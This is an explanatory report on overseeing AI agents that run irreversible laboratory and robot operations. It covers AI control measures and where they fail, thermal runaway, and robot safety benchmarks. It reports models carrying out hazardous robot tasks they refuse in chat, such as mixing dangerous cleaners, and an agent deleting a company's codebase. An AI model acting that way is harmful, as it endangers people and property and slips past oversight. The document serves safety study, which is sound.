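# Control protocols for AI agents whose actions are irreversible physical operations

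## How do AI agents operate physical equipment, and how are agents usually overseen?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, looking at the result and choosing again. Most agents act on software by editing files, running code or sending messages. Some now run physical equipment, including liquid handlers (robots that pipette), robot arms, lasers and parts of particle accelerators, where a wrong action can destroy a sample, damage the equipment or injure someone. An early example, Coscientist, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a small liquid handler in 2023. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on validating protocols for such robots, Coscientist corrected its own coding errors by consulting the equipment manual as it worked.

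Researchers developed the usual oversight methods for agents that work in software, where an engineer can often restore an earlier copy. It is far from obvious that these methods also work for physical actions that can't be undone, such as emptying a tube. Tracing a single command from the agent to the equipment helps show where they might fail.

### One pipetting step, from the model to the well

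Suppose an agent has to move a little dye from a trough into one well of a 96-well plate, a plastic tray with 96 small cups. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes most of how this works in VERID, Google's software layer between AI agents and a laboratory workbench.

The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that ordinary software around the model detects and runs. In VERID, the agent writes a short program for one stage of the experiment and submits it through a dispatch tool. If the program passes a simulated run, the server starts executing it. Each instruction (for example, draw up this much from this trough at this height) goes to a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a particular device. VERID's drivers are written in Python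 and build on PyLabRobot, an open-source package for controlling liquid handlers.

From here on, ordinary machine control takes over, just as it would if a person had written the program. The driver sends the instruction in the machine's own command format to the controller, a small computer inside the liquid handler. The controller runs motors that carry the pipetting head across the deck and lower the tip into the trough. Another motor pulls back a piston, which lowers the pressure in the tip and draws liquid in. Over the well, the piston moves forward and pushes the liquid out. In other equipment, the controller might operate a valve, a heater or a laser instead. A reply then returns through the same chain, reporting either that the operation finished or that an error occurred.

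Unless the machine has a sensor for the liquid itself, a reply of "finished" means roughly that the motors reached their target positions. In an example from Delley and colleagues, an agent had to dilute four dyes two-fold, eleven times in a row, and it used the default tip height, which was the floor of the well. Small height differences between the pipetting channels left some tips pressed against the plastic, and no dye came out of them until they lifted off. Dense dye also sat at the bottom of the wells, so the tips carried too much of it to the next well. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. Over eleven steps, that would make the dye 40 to 90 times weaker than at the start, instead of the planned 2,000 times or so.

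The agent noticed from the absorbance readings that something was wrong. It guessed that the cause was poor mixing, which was at most part of the cause. A human operator found the blocked tips by watching video of the wells from the side. With the tips 1.5 mm above the well floor and a better mixing routine, the dilution factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

A single tool call can also trigger many physical movements. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard*, which introduces a common driver format for laboratory and factory devices, describes the company's model Claude moving a laser slightly, checking through a camera where the beam went, and trying again. Claude then used what it had learned to write a script that aligns the laser with one command, with no further reasoning between the steps. Anyone who oversees the agent by reviewing each tool call sees only that command when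 the script runs, not the individual movements.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and robots run it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*. At round *t*, the agent has a history *h_t* of past actions and measurements, and it picks an experiment *a_t* from the set *A(h_t)* of experiments that are feasible at that point. The laboratory runs the experiment and returns an observation *o_t*, which is added to the history before the next round. Each experiment has a cost *c(a_t)* in material, time and instrument use.

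The problem this notation describes differs from most software tasks in two ways. The feasible actions depend on the history, since an agent cannot use a reagent that an earlier round used up. The agent also receives only measurements of the sample and never sees its full state. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the realistic version as a partially observable problem, in which hidden properties of the material and the instruments change while the agent works.

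Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments with Bayesian optimization rather than a language model. This statistical method picks the next trial based on both the predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. It typically sets values, such as a concentration or temperature, in a procedure that people wrote. A language-model agent can write the procedure, which makes it useful but also means many more things can go wrong.

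### What agents operate in late 2026

One of the most complete systems so far is AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that separate agents search the literature, select reagents, design the protocol, write the code, run the hardware and analyse the results. AutoDNA presents each instrument to the agents as a set of "atomic services", small operations that each have a plain-language description and a standard code interface. In one demonstration, the system encoded digital data as DNA, synthesized, stored and sequenced the DNA, and recovered the data correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations in all. InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026) adds that AutoDNA can work with more than 20 kinds of equipment, and that in another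 test it found a cancer-linked mutation that clinical testing had already identified in the same sample.

In October 2026 Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported that agents connected to laboratory robots had run repeated cycles of molecular design and found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a screen from the same programme against the protein myoglobin, in which the system for a while mistakenly rated a molecule as an improvement. Once it added controls, they showed that the molecule did not recognize the target at all. The system changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. The published tests of VERID itself used nothing more hazardous than food colouring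 and water.

AI agents can design more experiments in a day than a person can review carefully. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston, aiming to make protein more cheaply without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost 40% below the previous best. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, a program did the first screening, checking whether each design made scientific sense and whether the robots could carry it out.

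Other systems mainly translate people's instructions into robot commands. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's goals into the language of a particular robot. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) uses one model to convert a written protocol into structured commands and a second model to check them. In its demonstration, the robot was given a single sentence and dispensed three liquids into the right wells.

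Anthropic describes pilot projects in which AI agents work with robot arms and lasers. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. It ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

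That last figure leaves about one case in 140, and it comes from a narrow task with a clear measure of success. Laboratories with less well-defined work need people for more varied reasons. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products through the night, at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. The run stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in remotely, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also decide what the laboratory should investigate and have to check its findings. A 2023 *Nature* paper on the A-Lab's new materials needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

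AutoDNA also relied on less visible human work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked the laboratory and stepped in for a few equipment failures, though whether that amounts to enough oversight is disputed. The models seem to have particular trouble with physical faults. When protein samples foamed during a pilot at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude towards the idea that the errors were physical and that changing the code would not fix them.

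### AI control, and what it takes for granted

Overseeing the agent's decisions is a separate job from maintenance work such as fixing jams. Much of the thinking about this oversight is called AI control, which covers measures meant to keep an AI agent's actions safe even if its operators cannot trust the agent. These measures allow for the possibility that training failed to produce a well-behaved model.

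Three oversight measures are common. In monitoring, a program or another model reads the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, often for a person to review. In trusted editing, a trusted model or program rewrites a suspicious action before it takes effect. In approval, the action does not take effect until a person or a program permits it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent safety, distinguishes the first two by whether the overseer flags the agent's output or changes it.

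None of these safeguards is fully reliable, even in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, lists human oversight and content filters among the safeguards for systems in use. It finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and suggests that some harms may require several layers of safeguards at once. The previous edition's update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), singles out systems that act for their users as an emerging challenge for oversight.

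These oversight measures would have worked poorly in the experiment with the blocked pipette tips, even though the agent was not working against anyone. A monitor reading the agent's program would have seen a default height and, most likely, nothing to flag. An approver would have seen the same program. A trusted editor could have raised the tips by 1.5 mm, but only if someone had known they needed raising. The measures would have fallen short because they rely on facts about software that are so ordinary that people seldom state them.

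A laboratory log may not show what physically happened. It records commands, and VERID calculates the volume in each well from what those commands should have moved. In software, by contrast, if the log records that an agent deleted a file, the file is gone. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. Measurements can also be misleading. In one VERID experiment, one of eight pipetting channels seemed to deliver 28 to 47% too little dye. Further tests by the agent showed that this channel was fine and the other seven had been delivering too much, because a film of concentrated dye clung to the inside of their tips.

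Overseers of software can also run a doubtful command in an isolated copy of the system and expect it to behave much like the original. The nearest equivalent in a laboratory is a digital twin, a simulation kept in sync with the real equipment, but it includes only the physics that someone programmed into it. *AEGIS* notes that the twin in an earlier system, PRISM, shows the robot and the plates moving but not the liquid going in and out of the tip.

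Waiting for approval can also cause problems. A paused program normally stays as it was, but a paused experiment keeps changing while the robot is stopped: liquid evaporates from open wells, mixtures settle, and reagents age. In one of the pilots Anthropic describes, at the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and must stop it at the right moment. If the agent has to wait for someone's approval first, it may stop the reaction too late.

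The last assumption is that most changes can be reverted. This is not always true even in software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a company's entire codebase in July 2025 as a case of irreversible harm beyond what users expected. But a physical sample is harder to back up than code. Chen and colleagues observe that steps such as curing (hardening a material) and annealing (heating it to change its structure) have delayed and sometimes irreversible effects. They add that the same recipe can give a different material depending on the order and timing of the steps, so repeating it may not reproduce a lost sample.

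## When can a physical operation no longer be undone?

Database engineers had to plan for actions that no program could undo long before laboratories had AI agents. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of changes that a system either completes in full or cancels entirely. If a bank transfer fails after the money has left one account, the system puts it back. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes one way to do this. The system logs the old value whenever it changes something, and it cancels a transaction by working back through the log and restoring those values. Jim Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth after killing the Minotaur. Following the string back did not undo the killing, and restoring old values in a database likewise does not undo a physical action.

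### Undoing an action and making up for it

Jim Gray called an action "protected" if the system can undo it and "real" if nothing can. Changing a database record is a protected action, while paying out cash or moving an airplane's wing flaps is a real one. In the Dr. Dobb's interview *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, he gave two more examples of real actions, drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

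The usual remedy for an action that can't be undone is a compensating transaction. If a company has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment for the difference. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied this idea to long jobs. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions *T1*, *T2*, …, *Tn*, each with its own compensating transaction *C1*, *C2* and so on. If the job fails after *T3*, the system runs *C3*, *C2* and *C1*. This doesn't necessarily restore the original state, as *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* points out. A traveller who cancels a hotel room may get a full refund, but by then the hotel may have turned another guest away.

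Physical operations fall into similar categories. An operation is reversible if a later action restores the earlier state. It is compensable if nothing restores that state but a later action can make up for the loss, which usually takes extra material, time or money. Some operations are neither. Compensable operations still count as irreversible, so the term covers operations that waste a plastic tip as well as those that cause a fatal accident.

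Gray handled real actions by postponing them. The system keeps a list of them while it does everything it can still cancel, and carries them out only once the transaction is certain to go ahead. This suits a cash machine, which can check the account before it pays out. It is much less useful in a self-driving laboratory, where the agent needs the result of one physical operation to choose the next. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for such laboratories, nevertheless adopts the database model, including a "rollback" after a failure, even though a rollback cannot remove a dispensed liquid from a mixture.

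### The same command in different circumstances

Suppose a robot carries a plate to the pipetting head and adds a little dye to a well of water. The robot can undo the move by carrying the plate back, but it can't undo adding the dye, because nothing on its deck can separate dye from water. The loss is still easy to make up for with a fresh plate.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on Anthropic's work with laboratories, describes an agent measuring a dose-response curve in the Carnegie Mellon pilot, with a dye standing in for the drug. Without anyone intervening, the agent judged the curve too poor to accept, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a new one, with the highest concentration cut from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre.

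Now suppose the well holds the last of a patient's tissue sample. The robot receives the same command, with the same volume and coordinates, but a mistake can no longer be compensated for. To judge how serious a dispense is, one has to know what is in the well and whether the laboratory has more of it.

An operation can become irreversible during an experiment. If a laboratory has five tubes of a reagent and each mistake uses up one, it can make up for the first four mistakes but not the fifth.

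In a synthesis, each step acts on the product of the step before. A laboratory that overheats a mixture usually has to throw it away and start again from fresh ingredients. This wastes little early on, but a mistake at the ninth step of ten also destroys the work of the previous eight.

Gray noted that a database can cancel one of several overlapping changes if they are all additions and subtractions, because their order makes no difference. If one transaction adds 50 dollars to an account and another subtracts 20, the system can cancel the first without affecting the second. Chemistry mostly lacks this option, because the order of steps such as adding an ingredient and heating a mixture usually matters. If an agent forgets to add an ingredient before heating, adding it afterwards may do nothing useful or have a quite different effect.

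An agent that changes a reactor's target temperature can change it back instantly, but the contents of the vessel take longer to respond. A change to the feed is harder to correct, because closing a valve stops more material from entering but doesn't remove what is already inside, and any unreacted material can still react later. Whether an operator can reverse either change depends largely on how soon the correction comes.

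### What a mistake can destroy

Some losses are easier to make up for than others. Lost material is often the cheapest to replace, unless the sample was unique. Damaged equipment can usually be repaired or replaced, but this takes time and can be expensive. In the pilot at the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent controlled about $700,000 worth of laser hardware overnight, within limits that people had set.

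Treatment and clean-up can reduce the harm from injuries and from releases of toxic or flammable material, but compensation cannot bring back someone who has died, and the people affected never agreed to the experiment.

An experiment can also become invalid while every machine works normally. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a project in which the company Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 dispenses to learn how precisely its robots pipette. About a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates rather than from pipetting. Tetsuwan found the problem in its data and changed the experiment, for instance by dispensing into the wells in random order.

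Unlike most physical mishaps, a loss of validity can sometimes be reversed. If the records show what happened, an analyst may be able to correct the figures or leave out the affected wells. Without such records, researchers may not know that anything needs correcting. Limits that protect a machine also don't necessarily protect the experiment, since, according to the essay, an agent can keep every instrument within its permitted range and still use up a unique sample or spoil a comparison between groups.

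### The point of no return

Timing matters most when a process keeps going by itself. Many chemical reactions give off heat, and most reactions speed up as they get hotter. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the rate of heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. But a vessel loses heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between it and its coolant. A thermal runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it.

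As an invented example, suppose a vessel has cooling water at 20 °C, and at 30 °C the reaction produces 1 kilowatt of heat and the cooling removes 1 kilowatt. At a vessel temperature of *T* °C, the reaction produces 2^((*T* − 30)/10) kilowatts and the cooling removes (*T* − 20)/10 kilowatts. The last column of the table applies if an operator can double the cooling in an emergency.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | Heat removed with double cooling |
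|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 1 kW | 1 kW | 2 kW |
| 35 °C | 1.4 kW | 1.5 kW | 3 kW |
| 40 °C | 2 kW | 2 kW | 4 kW |
| 50 °C | 4 kW | 3 kW | 6 kW |
| 60 °C | 8 kW | 4 kW | 8 kW |
| 70 °C | 16 kW | 5 kW | 10 kW |

If something warms this vessel to 35 °C, it drifts back to 30 °C without any help. Above 40 °C it gets hotter and hotter, and only an intervention can stop it. At 50 °C, doubling the cooling still works, because the cooling then removes 6 kilowatts while the reaction produces 4. At 70 °C, exactly the same intervention fails. The point of no return is 60 °C, and it depends on the emergency cooling as much as on the reaction. (Real reactions eventually run out of ingredients, and real cooling systems have an upper limit, so actual curves are messier.)

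Engineers describe the time available for a correction as the process safety time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The period starts with a failure in the process or its control system, and it ends with the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. The standard treats this as a property of the process alone, so buying a faster computer doesn't lengthen it. The safety function has to fit inside it:

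time to detect the failure + time to decide + time to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

The response time is easy to forget. A cooling valve may open in a second, but the vessel can take many minutes to cool. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, says the safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

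Definitions differ on when the period ends. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, under which the period ends at the deadline for completing the corrective action. In a runaway reaction, that deadline can come well before anything bursts.

### Ten minutes at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a runaway reaction destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs what happened. The company was making its 175th batch of a fuel additive. The operator started heating the reactor at about 11:00 am and probably followed the usual procedure of turning the heating off once the reaction was producing enough heat of its own. The next step was to start the cooling, but the temperature kept rising.

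At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. They came back, and one of them, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then out to the reactor. He told a worker that he expected a fire, waved people away and returned to the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed him, the operator beside him and two workers who were leaving the reactor area. It injured 32 others, including 28 members of the public at nearby businesses. The soil and groundwater were still contaminated when the Board published its report almost two years later.

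The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. Its laboratory tests also showed why there was so little time to act. The mixture could undergo two heat-producing reactions, the intended one and, at a higher temperature, a much more violent one. During the second reaction, the temperature in the test cells rose by about 1,300 °C per minute and the cells burst.

T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that breaks and lets material escape before the pressure gets too high. The company had set it to break at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board found that a relief device with that setting, whatever its size, would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting some of the liquid boil off and carry away heat and unreacted ingredients, and the second reaction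 would then never have started.

The process safety time therefore began when the cooling failed, before the ten minutes between the phone call and the explosion, and the last chance to prevent the explosion must have passed before 1:33 pm. Fetching an expert used up some of the time that remained. The operating procedures in use that day contained no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling, although an earlier version had told operators to open the water valves fully. The site had a second source of water, but the operator could not access it immediately.

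The company's earlier experience had been misleading. One of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which needed no cooling and sometimes needed extra heat. A small vessel has more surface for each litre of contents, so it loses heat more easily. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, and three of its first ten batches heated up unexpectedly. Operators brought those under control, and T2 later made its batches a third larger with no documented analysis of the effect on cooling. The operators' earlier successes gave little assurance that they could control the 175th batch.

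### Repeating, waiting and measuring

Most software treats trying again, pausing and checking as safe responses to uncertainty. In a laboratory, each of them can change the experiment.

Gray required that a database be able to repeat an undo or redo step without further effect. The system checks a version number and does nothing if the change is already in place. But a pipette that repeats a dispense doubles the dose, and if a reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the liquid went in. Numbering the commands, as Gray proposed for real actions, lets a controller discard a duplicate of a completed command. This helps less if the first attempt stopped halfway and delivered an unknown amount. Retrying can also worsen the original fault. At Genentech, Claude retried in a well full of bubbles and produced more.

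Waiting has effects too, since a paused experiment keeps changing. At T2, every minute of delay made the reactor hotter.

Measuring is the least obvious of the three. Reading a database record doesn't change it, so Gray's system doesn't need to log reads. Laboratory drivers also distinguish commands that read from commands that write, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that a command labelled "read" may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen. For example, too much laser light can bleach a sample under a microscope. An overseer who asks for an extra reading to check a result may therefore use up part of the sample.

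A missed measurement can be just as irreversible. If no sensor recorded a reactor's temperature ten minutes ago, nobody can go back and measure it. By contrast, some of the databases that Gray discussed keep every old value, so an accountant can look up in March what the books showed in December.

### How many agent actions are irreversible?

The best available count of irreversible agent actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

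Anthropic's sample of agent calls is a poor guide to laboratories. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. The sample probably overstates the share of coding, because a programming agent that edits files repeatedly makes far more calls than an agent that finishes its job in a few steps. One group of calls involved moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, but Anthropic can't tell which actions in the sample were real and which were simulations or tests. Privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

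In a pipetting experiment, the share of irreversible actions would be far higher, since practically no dispense can be undone. Most dispenses are also trivial, because another plate costs little. The share of actions that cannot be compensated for would be a more useful measure, but Anthropic did not measure it.

Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences. This is a serious limitation for physical equipment, because whether an action can be undone may depend on when the next call comes. Turning on a heater is easy to reverse a minute later, but may be impossible to reverse if the agent's next call comes too late.

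## Can the model's own judgement keep it safe?

The simplest way to protect a laboratory would be to rely on the model itself. Current models can explain why nobody should heat a sealed container, so a capable one might notice such a hazard in its own plan and then decline or ask for help. It might even catch dangers that nobody had thought to write a rule for. (An agent that causes harm on purpose is a different problem, which good judgement wouldn't solve.)

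The model's own judgement can fail, as it did when samples foamed in Genentech's pilot. Claude was running a BCA assay, a standard test of how much protein a sample contains, with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. When bubbles caused an error, Claude treated it as a likely software problem and tried again in the same well, which made things worse. Anthropic reports that researchers had to guide it to the physical cause. After that, Claude behaved correctly.

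Retrying a dropped connection may well work, but pipetting again into a foaming sample stirs in more air. Claude could use this fact once someone had pointed it out, so its main difficulty was using an error to work out what had happened in the well.

A model can write commands that are valid code but dangerous to carry out, for instance because the steps are in the wrong order. *Safe-SDL* calls this the "syntax-to-safety gap". The paper reports that current models show significant failures on LabSafety Bench, a benchmark of laboratory safety. It argues that language models work from statistical patterns and lack a causal understanding of physical processes. This explanation seems too sweeping, because models answer many questions about physical danger well. Their performance drops mainly when they have to look at a scene or act in it.

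### Recognizing danger in text and on video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals had collected. One part has 319 short written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four options, judge how severe it would be, and determine whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.

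In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic picked the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. Top models scored only 74% when judging whether an action was safe. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognizing risks was 27 percentage points lower on short generated videos of dangerous situations than in text, and GPT-5's was 40 points lower.

The models also struggled with the robot's physical limits. They were given a rule, such as a maximum weight of 20 kg, and asked to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle without breaking it. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the rule. The shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.

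All these models are more than a year old, so the exact figures matter less than where the models did badly. A laboratory agent has to judge actions on equipment whose limits it knows only from a description, and sometimes it has to do this through a camera.

### Refusing in text and complying on a robot

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse to describe a harmful act also refuse to perform it. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks for a two-armed robot at a table: putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in a pot of water, combining two labelled household cleaners that are dangerous to mix, and stabbing a baby doll that lies next to a loaf of bread. Apart from the stabbing, the instructions sound mundane, and the model has to work out the danger from the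 objects.

The researchers gave seven models the same five tasks and changed only the way the model took part.

| What the model did | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user who wanted step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text, in the role of a robot's controller | 84% |
| Wrote a program for a simulated robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Steered the simulated robot's grippers, with camera images | 19% |
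| Steered the grippers with camera images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the simulated robot's joint angles, with camera images | 19% |

Every model refused less often when it controlled the robot. Writing a program was the tested control method closest to how an agent runs a liquid handler, and it was only slightly safer than steering the grippers.

Failure to recognize the power bank on camera does not fully explain why the models didn't refuse the task. When they had the list of objects and only had to write a plan, they refused in 68 of 70 samples, but they never refused when they had the same list and steered the grippers.

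Sun and colleagues then ran 864 trials on a real robot with six of the models. The models refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they steered the grippers, compared with 19% for the same models in simulation. They refused 41% of the other 252 trials, in which they set the joint angles. Only three models took part in the joint-angle trials, and the two least cautious weren't among them, so the higher rate doesn't show that controlling joints makes a model more careful. Those two, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, refused none of their combined 201 trials on the real robot, although in text they had refused 100% and 76% of requests respectively.

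The models' refusals had little to do with how dangerous a task was. When steering the real grippers, they refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials, although stabbing a doll injures nobody. They refused tasks with the can or the power bank in only 8 of 254 trials, and with the toaster in none of 120. Some of the caution about the doll was sensible, since 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Another 22 were about what the doll represents. Most laboratory hazards are more like the can, because they don't look violent and a model can recognize the danger only if it knows what is inside and what heat will do to it.

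*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used four of the five tasks, without the cleaners, to demonstrate software for testing robots. Six models attempted each task 20 times. Four refused to stab the doll in most trials, and no model refused any other task more than 5% of the time. These results agree closely with RoboHarm's, except that in RoboHarm GPT-6 Astra refused half of its toaster trials when it set joint angles on the real robot, because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. However, the two papers share several authors, the same kind of robot and possibly some trials, so *Inspect Robots* is not an independent replication.

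### Why the models went ahead

Sun and colleagues read the transcripts from the real robot and found several kinds of failure. The most common was misidentifying the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll, or even as human-shaped.

In other trials, the model identified the object but didn't consider what would happen to it. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaners in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, but still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. In 174 trials, a model went along with putting the can on the burner. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in those transcripts, though they bring up these hazards when asked in text. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with the stabbing three times after correctly recognizing the doll.

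The models also rarely refused once they had started a task. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the start, typically when a camera on the robot's wrist showed the object up close. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already legible in the first image. The models seem to check for danger once at the start and rarely again, which is a problem in laboratory work, where an operation may become irreversible only partway through.

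Better cameras would probably help with the first kind of failure and do little for the others. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that only call software tools. Across 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether it would make an unsafe tool call. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker when the model chose an action. Restoring this signal stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so there must be other causes too.

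RoboHarm is limited by its single wording for each task, its small number of trials per model and task, and its use of a language model to label the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues add that models probably refuse more often when they realize they are being tested, so refusals outside tests could be rarer still. The benchmark also measures whether a model refuses a person's request, but a laboratory agent may make its most serious mistakes in its own plans. The trials don't test whether models judge their own plans more strictly than other people's instructions.

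### Following a rule that someone has written down

A laboratory could make the model's job easier by stating the rules. Google DeepMind tests this with robots that use two models, one to plan and supervise and another to control the movements. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the supervising model.

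According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the supervising model has to refuse tasks that violate an operational limit, trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close, and hold back tasks that the movement model is unlikely to manage. If the instruction or the scene is unclear, it has to ask a person for help. These requirements are much closer to what a laboratory needs than a test of refusals. When Claude had trouble with the bubbles, for example, asking for help would have been better than guessing.

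Google's launch posts don't give any scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety report. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, do include a chart of two other safety tests for the new supervising model, ER 2. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software company's blog, lists the figures:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
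|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so Google doubled its score on safety instructions in less than four months. This is good evidence that training can reduce at least some of these weaknesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% on Google's test of safety instructions but refused nothing on the real robot in RoboHarm. Google's test gives the model the constraint, while in RoboHarm it has to infer the danger. Google's test also measures how well a model respects constraints while reasoning about a task, which may be easier than respecting them while moving an arm. A high score on Google's test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle hazards it isn't told about.

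Even 97.9% is low if mistakes can't be undone. If an agent has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking a rule at each decision like those in the test, its chance of getting through *n* decisions without a violation is 0.979^*n*, which falls below one half at *n* = 33. Most routine operations are easier than benchmark questions, so the actual error rate per operation should be much lower. But there are many more of them, and AutoDNA's data storage demonstration alone took over 11,000 operations.

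Tests may also make the models look better than they are by giving them time to think. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that many robot evaluations pause the environment while the model thinks. A reacting mixture would keep changing during that time, so the model's observations may be out of date by the time it acts.

Google doesn't recommend relying on the model's judgement either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Many laboratories would be such settings. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also describes its models' ability to stop when people come near as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

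### What the model's judgement can add

Fixed rules miss hazards too. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *LEASH* that limits on a robot's movements can prevent every collision and still let the arm lower a phone into a bowl of water. Nobody can list all such combinations in advance, but a model that has learned that water damages phones might detect the danger.

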